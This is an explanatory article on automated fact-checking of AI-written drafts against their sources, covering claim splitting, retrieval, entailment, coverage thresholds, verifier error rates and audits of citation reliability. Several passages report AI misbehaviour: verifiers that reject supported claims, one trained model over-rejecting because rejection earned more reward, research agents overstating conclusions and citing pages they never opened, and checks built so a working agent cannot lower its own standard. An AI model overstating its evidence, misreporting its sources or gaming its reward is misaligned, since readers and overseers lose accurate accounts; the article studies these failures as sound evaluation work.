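*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tested a rigid form of splitting, in which small open models had to find separate evidence for the who, what, when, where, why and how of each claim. On short claims based on Wikipedia, this lowered one model's accuracy by 27.6 percentage points compared with asking it directly for a verdict. Dey and Collomosse then added a step in which the model compared the extracted evidence with the complete claim. This recovered 53.2 per cent of the lost accuracy across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting had done harm. The pieces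 are useful for finding evidence, but the verifier should check the full sentence before approving it.

Huang and colleagues avoid some of these errors by giving one verdict per sentence, and a sentence fails if any part of it does.

### Restoring the context

The sentence "It began opening on Sundays that March" is useless as a search query because "it" and "that March" are unclear outside the draft. The verifier has to turn the sentence into something like "The town library began opening on Sundays in March 2024". Researchers call this decontextualisation. *DecMetrics* describes two ways to do it. A program can match pronouns to the names they stand for, or a language model can rewrite the claim with the missing details.

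A verifier can raise a false alarm when a claim lacks context. A standard test set for fact-checkers includes the claim "Lawson was first established in 1975". Its annotators labelled it true, and the Japanese company of that name does date from 1975. The verifier built by Huang and colleagues rejected the claim because the brand goes back to an American dairy store of 1939. Adding "in Japan" to the claim would have removed the ambiguity.

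A verifier can easily lose qualifiers at this stage. To test fact-checkers, Huang and colleagues altered real sentences from AI-written reports. One original sentence described a study of 245 Duolingo users, in which persistence, along with motivation and age, was "among the factors associated with better listening scores". The altered version made persistence the primary factor and gave the others little influence. If a verifier shortens either sentence to "persistence improves listening scores", it can no longer tell them apart and may approve the altered one.

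Rewriting a claim can also add something that isn't in the draft. Dey and Collomosse reduce this risk by leaving the claim unchanged and copying the evidence word for word. How much of the draft the verifier reads also matters, because a qualifier may be several pages away from the sentence it limits, and a tool that checks only the neighbouring sentences will miss it.

### Finding the passages

When a source is too long for the verifier's context window, the software has to select passages, a step called retrieval. Singh's system cuts the documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the claim the same way and retrieves the five passages whose embeddings are closest to the claim's.

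Closeness in meaning is only a rough guide to evidence. For the claim about satisfied members, the closest passage in the annual report might give the number of members, which has no bearing on whether they were satisfied. The search can also miss a passage that establishes the claim in unfamiliar terms.

Showing that a source supports a claim takes less searching than showing that it doesn't. One passage can establish that the library opened on Sundays, but a verifier has to read or search the whole report before calling the survey a fabrication. If it checks only five passages, it can't distinguish an invented survey from one on a page it didn't retrieve.

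A verifier that splits a draft into small claims also has to find the specific sentences that bear on each claim, not just the right document. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied 399 complex claims that people had posted on Twitter during breaking news. Human annotators marked the sentences that bore on each part of a claim. Splitting the claims improved the model's verdicts only when each part came with its own marked sentences. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every part, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse.

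### Does the passage entail the claim?

A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. The library's annual report gives a rise in visitors from 40,000 to 46,000, which entails the claim that visitors rose by 15 per cent, because 6,000 is 15 per cent of 40,000. The report entails this claim even though it never states the percentage, and would still entail it if the library had miscounted its visitors.

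The verifier decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it, or do not settle it. The results for the library draft are below.

| Claim with its context restored | What the annual report contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the library rose by 15 per cent from 2023 to 2024 | 40,000 visits in 2023 and 46,000 in 2024 | Supported |
| The library began opening on Sundays in March 2024 | The same statement | Supported |
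| Sunday opening brought in 6,000 extra visits | The rise and the change of hours, with nothing to connect them | Not settled |
| In a survey, 91 per cent of members were satisfied | No survey | Not settled |

If the draft had said that Sunday opening began in May, the report would have contradicted it.

Language models often accept a passage as support for a claim it doesn't entail. Dey and Collomosse call one such shortcut topical overlap, where the passage concerns the right people or event but gives a different date, quantity or action. In one of their examples, the model reached the correct verdict but cited a passage that gave the wrong date, a mistake that scoring only the verdicts would have missed.

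Evidence is patchwork when the sources support each part of a claim separately but don't support the claim as a whole. Suppose a draft says that 300 people came to the library's first Sunday opening. One document mentions the opening, and another says that 300 people came to a book fair. Every element of the sentence is in the sources, but neither document says that 300 people came to the opening.

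Dey and Collomosse measure how often the passage a system cites entails the claim it has marked as supported. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct verdict 67.4 per cent of the time, but the cited passage entailed the claim in only 29.7 per cent of its "supported" verdicts. A trained classifier judged the entailment, so its errors affect the second figure. Still, the gap is large enough to justify making a verifier quote its evidence and then checking the quotation against the claim.

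Verifiers can also be too strict. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) gives an example in which a claim was about an event on 31 January and the source was published on 1 February. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, gave too much weight to the publication date and rejected the claim, even though the source supported it.

After judging each part of a sentence, the verifier combines the results into one verdict. Under the rules that Huang and colleagues use, a sentence is contradictory if any part is contradicted, and inconclusive if no part is contradicted but at least one is unsettled. An error in one part can therefore change the verdict on the whole sentence. Akhter and colleagues found that leaving a part undecided did much less harm to the final verdict than confidently mislabeling it, which is a good reason to let the verifier return "not settled" instead of forcing a yes or no on every claim.

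### Telling the generator what is missing

The Corroborator's written feedback is more useful than a bare rejection, which leaves the generator to guess which claim failed and why. In one example from Waites, the engine was documenting its own features, and a draft credited it with "comprehensive provenance tracking", meaning a full record of where its documents came from. The Corroborator agreed that the system stored the documents but found "no explicit provenance chain" linking them. The Composer could then keep the statement about storage and drop the one about tracking.

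Another draft claimed that agents routinely use the labels on earlier documents to guide new work. The Corroborator's feedback was that the evidence contained one such case, and that a user had asked for it. In both examples, the feedback identifies the claim, describes what the sources contain and explains the difference, which is nearly enough information to write the correction.

Singh's checker first turns each failed claim into a new search query, in case the earlier search missed evidence. A revising model then receives the section, the failed claims and any new passages. It is told to change only the affected statements, and to remove or weaken a claim if the evidence is still insufficient. The system allows up to three rounds of this.

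One weakness is that the checker treats unsupported and contradicted claims as the same kind of failure. If a draft gives the wrong month for Sunday opening, the reviser should correct it, but an invented survey result should be deleted. The reviser could choose the right repair more easily if the feedback included the verdict and the source passage.

### One failed claim or a coverage score

Singh's system and the Corroborator also differ in how they turn verdicts on claims into a verdict on the text. Singh uses a coverage score:

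coverage = supported claims ÷ all claims

Two of the library draft's four claims are supported, so its coverage is 0.5. By default, Singh's system accepts a section when coverage reaches 0.8. The Corroborator fails a draft for a single unsupported claim, so it effectively requires a coverage of 1.

With a threshold of 0.8, a section of 20 claims can pass with four of them unsupported, even though the checker has identified all four. The score gives a minor date the same weight as the main finding. It also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. Three supported claims and one fabrication give a coverage of 0.75, which fails. If the checker splits one supported claim in two, coverage rises to 0.8 and the same text passes. Under the Corroborator's rule, splitting a supported claim does not change the result.

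The reason to use a threshold is that verifiers sometimes flag supported claims. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of supported claims and its errors are independent. A draft with 50 claims, all supported, would then pass the Corroborator's rule with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. With a threshold of 0.8, the draft would fail only if the verifier wrongly flagged more than ten claims, which is extremely unlikely. Singh still had this problem when testing a threshold of 0.9. Some legal documents used specialised phrasing that did not appear in the retrieved passages, so the checker rejected valid claims and triggered revisions that sometimes made the prose worse.

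A threshold allows for false alarms by tolerating some failed claims, but it also tolerates real fabrications. KPMG's report would still have been an embarrassment if four-fifths of its claims about named organisations had been right. For a document that people will rely on, it seems better to keep the strict rule and have the verifier recheck each flagged claim before it rejects the draft.

### Snippets, classifiers and agents

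Early systems compared short claims with short extracts. FActScore, from 2023, split a model's answer into small facts and checked them against retrieved evidence. SAFE, from 2024, ran a series of Google searches for each fact and judged whether the resulting snippets supported it. VeriScore, from the same year, worked similarly but checked only claims its developers considered verifiable.

A snippet may be enough to confirm when somebody was born, but it is less likely to be enough for a claim in a research report, because the evidence is often spread across a whole document. When Huang and colleagues tested snippet-based tools on such reports, SAFE and VeriScore each failed to identify more than half of the supported claims. Tools of this kind often labelled claims "unsupported" when the search found nothing useful.

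Other systems use an entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Singh uses one called DeBERTa-v3-large. It is small enough for the whole system to run on two modest graphics cards, which suits a hospital or law firm that cannot send its files to an outside company. But the classifier receives only the claim and the retrieved passages, so it cannot check how a term is defined elsewhere in the source.

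Dey and Collomosse use a classifier to check a language model's verdict. It scores every three-sentence passage in the retrieved documents against the full claim. A fixed rule can then overturn the language model's approval if no passage strongly supports the claim, or overturn its rejection. They don't rely on these scores alone, because a high score can come from matching words. The rule also can't correct the verdict when earlier steps picked out the wrong person or event.

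An agent can go back to the documents when it needs more. DeepFact-Eval, the verifier that Huang and colleagues built, works like this:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context.
2. It writes several search queries, aimed at different documents that might bear on the claim.
3. It retrieves documents through Google Search, and a cheaper model summarises them.
4. It puts follow-up questions to each document, asking for details that the claim depends on and the summary left out.
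5. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it gives a verdict with its reasons.

The follow-up questions are the verifier's main safeguard against approving a claim just because a source covers the same topic. A summary may show that a paper is about the right subject but omit the measurement or condition that determines whether it supports the claim. In the same tests, general-purpose research agents, which lacked this step, recognised most of the supported claims but also approved many unsupported ones because the topic loosely matched.

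DeepFact-Eval can also combine evidence from several documents. One claim it checked was that exact match, a common way to score short answers, works less well for long ones. The agent found some papers showing that exact match was standard for short answers, and others showing that similar measures agreed poorly with human judgements of long ones. Combining these findings is valid because the claim is general, so its parts don't have to describe the same event.

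DeepFact-Eval still makes mistakes, and one of them shows that a check may have to go beyond the cited paper. An AI-written report said that some researchers train dedicated models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval opened the cited paper, which attributed such a model to an earlier paper, and approved the claim. A human expert opened the earlier paper and found that it used existing language models as judges rather than training a new one. In another case, DeepFact-Eval confirmed that a system had been tested on three named sets of questions, but overlooked an error in the draft's description of them. The draft called all three "multi-hop", meaning that each answer requires facts from several places, which is generally not true of one of the sets.

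Reading at this depth is expensive. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, with some loss of accuracy.

DeepFact-Eval also differs from the Corroborator in that it checks claims against the published literature rather than the sources supplied for the draft, so a claim can pass one check and fail the other. If a draft cites a particular paper, the verifier should open that paper even when it could find support elsewhere, because a reader who follows the citation will expect to find the evidence there. With that change, the agent design is the best match for a verifier with source access. A classifier is more useful as a first screen that takes little compute.

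### Deciding what to check before seeing the answer

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds safeguards to the agent design. The system checks work such as programs and mathematical answers. The paper does not test it on prose and source documents, so its value for a writing system can only be inferred by analogy.

One model arranges the claims in a graph that records which claims depend on which others. A claim can be no better established than the weakest claim it depends on. In the library draft, the 15 per cent rise depends on the figures for both years, so if the 2023 figure failed the check, the percentage would fail too.

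Another model lists the checks that the finished work must pass. It sees the task but not the working agent's description of its result, so the agent can't lower the standard by describing an easier goal. A different model then looks for ways that wrong work could pass every check or correct work could fail one. A document verifier could similarly write down what a source would have to contain before looking at the passage the generator cited.

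Separate models then propose a procedure for each check, run it and review the result. The system saves the evidence so that somebody can repeat the check. Ordinary software calculates the final verdict, and it never counts a crash, a timeout or an unavailable source as a pass. This last rule would be easy to add to a writing system and worth having, because a verifier whose search function has stopped working will find no contradictions, and the system could otherwise pass the draft.

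Models still write and interpret the checks, and they can make mistakes. On a set of command-line tasks, the system chose among several attempts at each task and picked wrongly in six of the 36 cases where the choice mattered. In two of the six, it had tested a failed attempt against files the working agent had left behind, which resembles checking KPMG's text against KPMG's own endnote. In another two, it read one clause of the task too literally and rejected the only correct attempt. Attaching the verifier to a working agent also made jobs take about ten times as long.

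### Three errors in a real paper

*Cross-Context Review* recommends reviewing a text in a session that contains nothing else. Version 2 of the paper corrects version 1 after an audit, and three of the corrections show what a verifier would have had to open to catch the errors.

Version 1 credited Tsui with finding that the self-correction blind spot grew from 45.2 per cent on simple arithmetic to 79.2 per cent on multi-step reasoning. According to version 2, those figures are not in Tsui's paper, so they count as fabrications here, whatever their origin. The same sentence correctly gave the average blind spot across 14 models as 64.5 per cent, a figure that appears in Tsui's abstract. A verifier that opened only the abstract and treated the sentence as one claim could easily have approved it.

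To catch the error, the verifier would have to separate the average from the two other figures, then search the full paper, including its tables and appendices, for both numbers. Tsui's introduction gives an early sign of the problem because it describes the gap as consistent across tasks of different difficulty. Tsui has revised the paper since 2025, so a careful verifier would check the edition that version 1 cited before reporting a fabrication. Checking only the references would not have caught the error. One round of review had found wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 entries in the reference list of *Cross-Context Review*, but the false figures still reached version 1.

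The next error was about the paper's own results. Version 1 ranked four ways of reviewing a text, with a fresh session at the top and a repeated review in the original session at the bottom. It stated that this ranking held in all three runs of the experiment, but it held in only one. The main table gave averages over the three runs, which can't show whether each run produced the same order. Anyone working from that table should have marked the statement as an unsupported inference.

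The evidence was in the result files for the individual reviews. A verifier would have to open them, calculate the scores for each of the three runs separately and compare the four methods within each run. It would then find that the individual runs contradict the claim, which the averages alone leave unsettled. A verifier therefore needs to be able to run calculations as well as read, and its sources need to include the data behind the tables.

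Version 1 also relied on a run whose origin the audit could not establish. To confirm that the run was genuine, a verifier would need the model's original responses, or session logs showing which model produced them and when. The review records do not contain the raw responses. Version 2 excludes the run and explains why. A verifier could have recommended the same change, but it could not have determined from those records whether the run was genuine.

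## How often is the verifier right?

The best verifier that Huang and colleagues tested gave the right verdict on 87 per cent of claims from AI-written research reports. A verifier can err by flagging a supported claim (a false alarm) or by letting an unsupported one through (a miss), and verifiers with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly in how their errors divide between the two. Even the best verifier may not be accurate enough to decide which claims to block, because most claims in a decent draft are supported, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

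### Testing the experts first

Researchers measure a verifier on claims whose correct verdicts they already know, usually from human experts. In a March 2026 study, Huang and colleagues first checked whether experts are reliable enough for this. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory, who proposed questions within their own expertise. AI systems wrote reports on those questions, and the specialists judged about 40 claims from each report.

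A quarter of the claims the specialists saw were hidden tests. Some were altered sentences like the one about Duolingo users, and the others were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source.

The specialists gave the right verdict on only 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims. The researchers had falsified 120 of the 143, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84 per cent if verdicts were marked simply as supported or not. The specialists probably accepted many false statements about their own subjects. They knew the batch contained hidden tests, and their full pay depended on passing them, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation.

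In three further rounds, the specialists saw an AI agent's verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed with the current answer. They changed the answer only if the agent had the better case. Each round used a stronger agent, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4, then 85.3, then 90.9 per cent. In the published breakdown of their decisions, the specialists corrected themselves after seeing a correct agent on 22.4 per cent of the hidden claims, and a wrong agent misled them on 2.8 per cent, so they did not simply defer to the agents. They were evidently much better at weighing evidence put in front of them than at finding it in a long literature.

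This procedure gives DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier, some advantage. It supplied the evidence in the last two rounds, so its arguments helped set the answers the researchers later used to score it. The hidden claims had fixed answers, but they make up less than a quarter of the test set. The specialists still got 9 per cent of the hidden claims wrong at the end, so some of the verifiers' apparent errors may be errors in the answers.

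### Seven in ten missed, or six in ten wrongly flagged

The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports. Huang and colleagues give each verifier's accuracy, its recall (the share of supported claims that it passes) and its precision (the share of the claims it passes that are in fact supported). The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the recall. They don't publish the rate of misses, but it can be estimated. For DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5, the steps are:

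1. The 120 falsified claims are unsupported, and so are 27.0 per cent of the other 501, which is about 135. That makes about 255 unsupported claims and 366 supported ones.
2. Recall is 91.9 per cent, so the verifier passes about 336 of the supported claims and flags about 30. The false-alarm rate is about 8 per cent.
3. Precision is 87.9 per cent, so those 336 claims are 87.9 per cent of everything it passes. It therefore passes about 383 claims in total, of which about 46 are unsupported.
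4. The miss rate is 46 ÷ 255, or about 18 per cent.

Calculating the miss rate from the published accuracy of 87.2 per cent instead gives about 20 per cent, so these figures are estimates. The same method gives the misses in the table below.

| Verifier | Model | Accuracy | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims missed (estimate) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 59% | 18% | Negligible |
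| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 42% | 37% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 1% | 71% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 11% | 39% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 12% | 21% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | 18% | Not given |

SAFE and FIRE judge claims from search snippets. FIRE was the most accurate of the four snippet-based tools in the study, but it was no more accurate than labelling every claim as supported, which would have been right about 59 per cent of the time. SAFE missed about as few unsupported claims as DeepFact-Eval did with GPT-5, but only because it flagged most claims as unsupported.

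GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, had the opposite fault. It almost never flagged a supported claim, but it approved about seven in ten unsupported ones. A larger search budget raised its cost to $0.28 per claim and slightly lowered its accuracy. If it were used to screen drafts, it would approve nearly everything, and users might mistake the lack of rejections for a sign that the drafts were good.

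DeepFact-Eval reduces both kinds of error, but at a higher cost. Checking claims in groups of ten raises the share of unsupported claims that get through from 21 to 39 per cent, by the estimate above. The researchers describe the loss of quality from grouping as minor, but this increase is large for a verifier meant to stop such claims. Accuracy also depends on the underlying model, and fell to 72.5 per cent with Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model.

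The researchers also ran DeepFact-Eval on older sets of claims. It agreed with the official answers on 84.6 per cent of SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and 82.0 per cent of Factcheck-Bench, a set of statements by chatbots. After they reviewed the disagreements, their estimates of its accuracy rose to 94.7 and 93.0 per cent. Many official answers seem to have been wrong or ambiguous, but a review that covers only disagreements can't lower the score, because it misses cases where the verifier agreed with a wrong official answer.

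### What a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged claim is really unsupported depends on the verifier's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of the draft's claims that are unsupported before checking.

Take 1,000 claims of which 5 per cent, or 50, are unsupported, and apply the estimated rates for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. It catches 82 per cent of the 50, which is 41. It also wrongly flags 8 per cent of the 950 supported claims, which is 76. Only 41 of its 117 flags are correct, or about a third. In general,

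share of flags that are correct = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

where p is the base rate, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

If 27 per cent of the claims are wrong, as among the test-set claims that nobody had deliberately falsified, about 79 per cent of the verifier's flags would be correct. If only 1 per cent are wrong, about 9 per cent of the flags would be correct. So improving the generator makes the flags less trustworthy, even if the verifier works exactly as well as before.

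The claims that pass are much more reliable. In the example, the verifier passes 883 claims, of which 9 are unsupported, which cuts the unsupported share from 5 per cent to about 1. The harm comes from treating every flag as correct. A generator that deleted all 117 flagged claims would lose 76 supported claims to remove 41 unsupported ones.

Checking the flagged claims again helps. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm about 34 of the 41 correct flags and 6 of the 76 false alarms. About 85 per cent of the remaining flags would then be right, but the second check would wrongly clear 7 unsupported claims that the first had caught. The same model reading the same passage will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

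These calculations assume the verifier does as well on an ordinary draft as it did on the test set. The researchers had falsified nearly half the unsupported claims in that set, and a generator's own errors could be easier or harder to catch.

### Strictness in newer models

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 date from 2025. Later models catch planted errors well, but most evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests they still raise many false alarms.

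*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, July 2026) gives the clearest figures. The researchers planted errors in about 60 per cent of the claims in a long report that cited web pages. One altered claim called a Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook page defines it as an infinite one. Eight models then judged whether the cited page supported the claim in 624 pairs of claim and citation. They rejected about 86 per cent of the subtlest alterations, such as understating a figure, and nearly 100 per cent of the most blatant. But they also rejected between 18 and 47 per cent of the citations that did support their claims.

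Leung and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number, and found no model clearly better than another at judging whether citations were supported. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.65, but GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 18 per cent of the supported citations and GPT-OSS-120B 47 per cent. The F1 scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini missed roughly 14 per cent of the unsupported citations and GPT-OSS-120B only about 2 per cent. A developer who chose between them on F1 alone could therefore pick a strict or a lenient verifier without realising it. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but its lead was within the margin of error.

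The study used a single report full of deliberate traps, in which fewer than a fifth of the citations supported their claims. Two of the eight models had also helped propose the official answers, although a human reviewed all of those answers.

A September test with a newer model found a milder form of the same caution. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks the citations in a scientific manuscript in a median of 11 minutes. Running on GPT-5.6 Terra and choosing among four verdicts, the tool agreed with a human annotator 71 per cent of the time. For 25 of 118 claims, it chose "partially supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported". These count as false alarms only if the gate rejects partially supported claims, as the Corroborator's rule presumably would.

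The best recent result is from November, when *ScientistCrew* (2026) presented a team of agents that write and check scientific papers. Its developers redirected some citations to the wrong paper and widened some claims beyond their evidence, but left the numbers alone so that no simple program could catch the changes. The auditing agents caught every planted error in each of three repetitions. They raised no false alarms on the untouched citations and only two on the untouched claims. Both were explanations that the paper argued for but had not measured, so a careful co-author might have flagged them too. This is encouraging, but the developers chose the errors and tested their own system, and planted errors may be more clear-cut than those a generator makes.

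Strictness can also be a by-product of training. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to return a verdict with its evidence and reasoning. For rejected claims, the model also gives the type of error and a suggested fix. On 1,590 claims, each paired with a source, it wrongly flagged 35.9 per cent of the supported claims and missed 25.4 per cent of the unsupported ones. If only 5 per cent of claims were unsupported, about one in ten of its flags would be correct.

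The researchers trace this to how they rewarded the model in training. When it rejected a claim, it could earn reward for naming an error and more for proposing a fix. When it approved a claim, it could earn reward only for leaving both out. Rejection therefore tended to earn more reward in doubtful cases. In one case, the source said that a regulation had "the goal of lowering greenhouse gas output", and the draft said that the policy was meant to reduce emissions. The model rejected this paraphrase, claiming that "emissions" was the broader term.

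The model has only three billion parameters, so its error rates are weak evidence about large commercial models. But the mechanism could affect any verifier whose developers reward it for finding faults. Yuan and colleagues also found that error rates on one set of claims do not reliably predict error rates on another. When they gave a larger version of the model extra training on the kinds of error it handled worst, its score rose by 14.9 points on one test set and fell by 12.4 on another, so its average barely changed.

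### Claims that fail only in combination

Test sets can also make verifiers look more accurate than they are. A false claim in these sets is usually a true one with one prominent detail changed, such as a number or the direction of a trend, so a model can score well by checking only the most prominent part of each claim.

Suppose the invented library's annual report also showed that children's visits rose from 10,000 to 11,000, and a draft included the sentence, "Visits rose to 46,000 in 2024, with the fastest growth among children." The total is correct, but the claim about children is false, because their visits grew by 10 per cent while visits as a whole grew by 15 per cent. No single sentence of the report contradicts the claim, so the verifier has to work out both rates and compare them.

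*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, April 2026) tested models on about 200 such claims for each of three kinds of evidence: clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. A model generated the claims, and people removed the ambiguous ones. The table gives the error rates of three models on trial reports and charts.

| Model | Evidence | Supported claims flagged | Ordinary false claims missed | Combined false claims missed |
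|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trial reports | 19.8% | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Charts | 44.1% | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trial reports | 24.3% | 8.4% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Charts | 47.4% | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Trial reports | 13.9% | 13.4% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Charts | 24.4% | 12.7% | 39.4% |

All eight commercial models in the study missed more of the combined claims than of the ordinary false ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look more careful than Gemini 3.0 Flash, but they also flagged many more supported claims, so they may just be stricter in general.

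To test this, Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence positively supported every part. One version of the instructions also told it to list the parts first. With these stricter instructions, it missed fewer false claims but wrongly flagged more true ones, and its two error rates moved towards Claude Sonnet 4.5's. More lenient instructions moved them the other way. None of the instructions made Gemini 3.0 Flash better at telling true claims from false ones. When the researchers trained a small open model on claims of this kind, it too became more likely to reject claims but no better at combining evidence. A developer who adds "be strict" to the verifier's instructions to reduce misses should therefore expect more false alarms.

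The models struggled more with combining the evidence than with finding it. When the researchers gave them the relevant facts as separate statements, accuracy on the combined claims did not consistently improve. It did improve when the researchers also stated how the facts fitted together. In the library example, a verifier with source access would have the four figures but would still have to work out the two growth rates and compare them.

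### How often do citations fail?

The value of a flag depends on the base rate, the share of claims in AI-written reports that are unsupported. Audits published in 2026 give very different estimates, partly because they define failure differently and partly because most use a language model as the judge, with the error rates just described.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues made the widest comparison in *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026). They had 14 models research questions on the web and write answers with citations. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a relevant page. But the judge found that the page supported the claim in only 39 per cent of cases for GPT-5 Mini, the worst of these models, and 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best. More searching made the citations less reliable. When the limit on searches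 and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Several of the same researchers later worked on the study by Leung and colleagues, which found that model judges reject many good citations. That makes the May figures look too low, though not all by the same amount. If a judge passes a share q of the citations, the true share of supported ones is

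(q − m) ÷ (1 − f − m)

where m and f are again the judge's miss and false-alarm rates. With the rates estimated above for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5's 77 per cent would correspond to a true figure of about 93 per cent, while GPT-5 Mini's 39 per cent would hardly change. This is only an illustration, because the judge in the May audit may have had other error rates, but it shows how much an audit's result can depend on its judge.

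The answer also depends on what counts as support. In June, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three open models had given in answers to biomedical research questions. All the citations were to real papers or other records. According to one model judge, 37.4 per cent supported the claim, 46.7 per cent supported it in part and 15.9 per cent pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6 per cent. By the first judge's figures, the failure rate is about 16 per cent if partial support counts as support and about 63 per cent if it does not.

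*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines a form of partial support in newer systems, in which a report's main conclusions are stronger than the whole body of cited evidence justifies. In a typical case, a report states a result from one experimental setting as a general rule. On one set of research questions, a model judge found material overstatement in 27 per cent of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, 51 per cent of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 per cent of those by Gemini Deep Research.

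One human annotator scored a sample of the same conclusions and confirmed 62 per cent of the judge's flags. Two annotators gave the same score only 58 per cent of the time, so people also disagree about exactly where overstatement begins. Even allowing generously for false alarms, overstatement is common in these systems. One probable cause is that they seldom read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2 per cent. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61 to 25 per cent.

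A claim can have a basis even when its citation fails. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced faulty sentences in reports by open research systems to the agent that introduced the fault. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final report introduced the fault in 84.7 per cent of them. Only about 31 per cent of that agent's errors were statements that went beyond the material it had received. In the rest, the statement matched the material, but the agent had left out the citation, given an incomplete one or relied on notes that had none. The automatic checker that produced these figures gave exactly the same label as human annotators for 76 per cent of 50 sampled sentences.

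Together, the audits suggest that a rate of 5 per cent unsupported claims would be good for an AI-written research report. At 16 per cent, about two-thirds of the flags from DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 would be correct.

### Why a rejection rate says nothing about accuracy

A verifier with a high rejection rate may be rejecting valid citations. In January 2026, İlter reported that an automated checker had flagged 17.0 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models as untraceable, and blamed much of this on invented references. İlter published a correction in November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which audited the same papers again using the authors' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. It found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 per cent.

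None of the checker's 939 flags corresponded to a fabricated reference. In many cases, the extraction had removed the space after an identifier, so the checker looked up the identifier together with the words that followed it. Other "references" were fragments of tables. The checker had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications. It did read the paper with the other four, but flagged none of them. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a verifier is catching real errors. This applies equally to a language model that judges whether a source supports a claim, although this checker was a conventional program that tested only whether references exist.

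The arithmetic explains why the rate is uninformative. The share of claims a verifier flags is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The share of claims that a verifier flags depends on three unknowns. If 5 per cent of claims are unsupported, the estimated error rates for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 give a share of 11.7 per cent. A perfect verifier would flag the same share of a draft in which 11.7 per cent of the claims were unsupported, and so would a program that picked 11.7 per cent of the claims at random.

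Rejection rates for whole drafts are even harder to interpret, because they also depend on length. The Perseverance Composition Engine reportedly rejects 52 per cent of drafts. Under its strict rule, a verifier with independent errors and a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent per claim would reject 53 per cent of faultless drafts containing nine claims.

To measure a verifier's accuracy, someone has to check a sample of its verdicts against the sources, including the claims it passed. Checking only the flagged claims measures false alarms but can't reveal misses. When errors are rare, a random sample of passed claims has to be very large. At the rate in İlter's second audit, a reader would have to check about 700 references to expect to find one fabrication. Planting known errors among verified claims, as Huang and colleagues did with their specialists, makes it possible to estimate both error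 rates from far fewer checks, if the planted errors resemble the ones the generator makes.

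## Can a draft pass the check and still be false?

A draft can pass the check and still be false, because a verifier checks whether the sources support a claim, and sources can be wrong. A verifier that read every document correctly would still pass a false claim that a document supported and reject a true claim that no document mentioned. The table gives an example of each combination for the invented library, with its annual report as the only source.

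| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The annual report supports it | The library began opening on Sundays in March 2024 | The library had 46,000 visits in 2024 (its door counter counted some people twice) |
| The annual report does not support it | The library spent more on staff in 2024 than in 2023 (its accounts show this, but the verifier does not have them) | In a survey, 91 per cent of members were satisfied (there was no survey) |

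The gate would hold back the sentence about staff and let the visitor figure through, even though the verifier would have judged both correctly.

### True claims that the sources do not support

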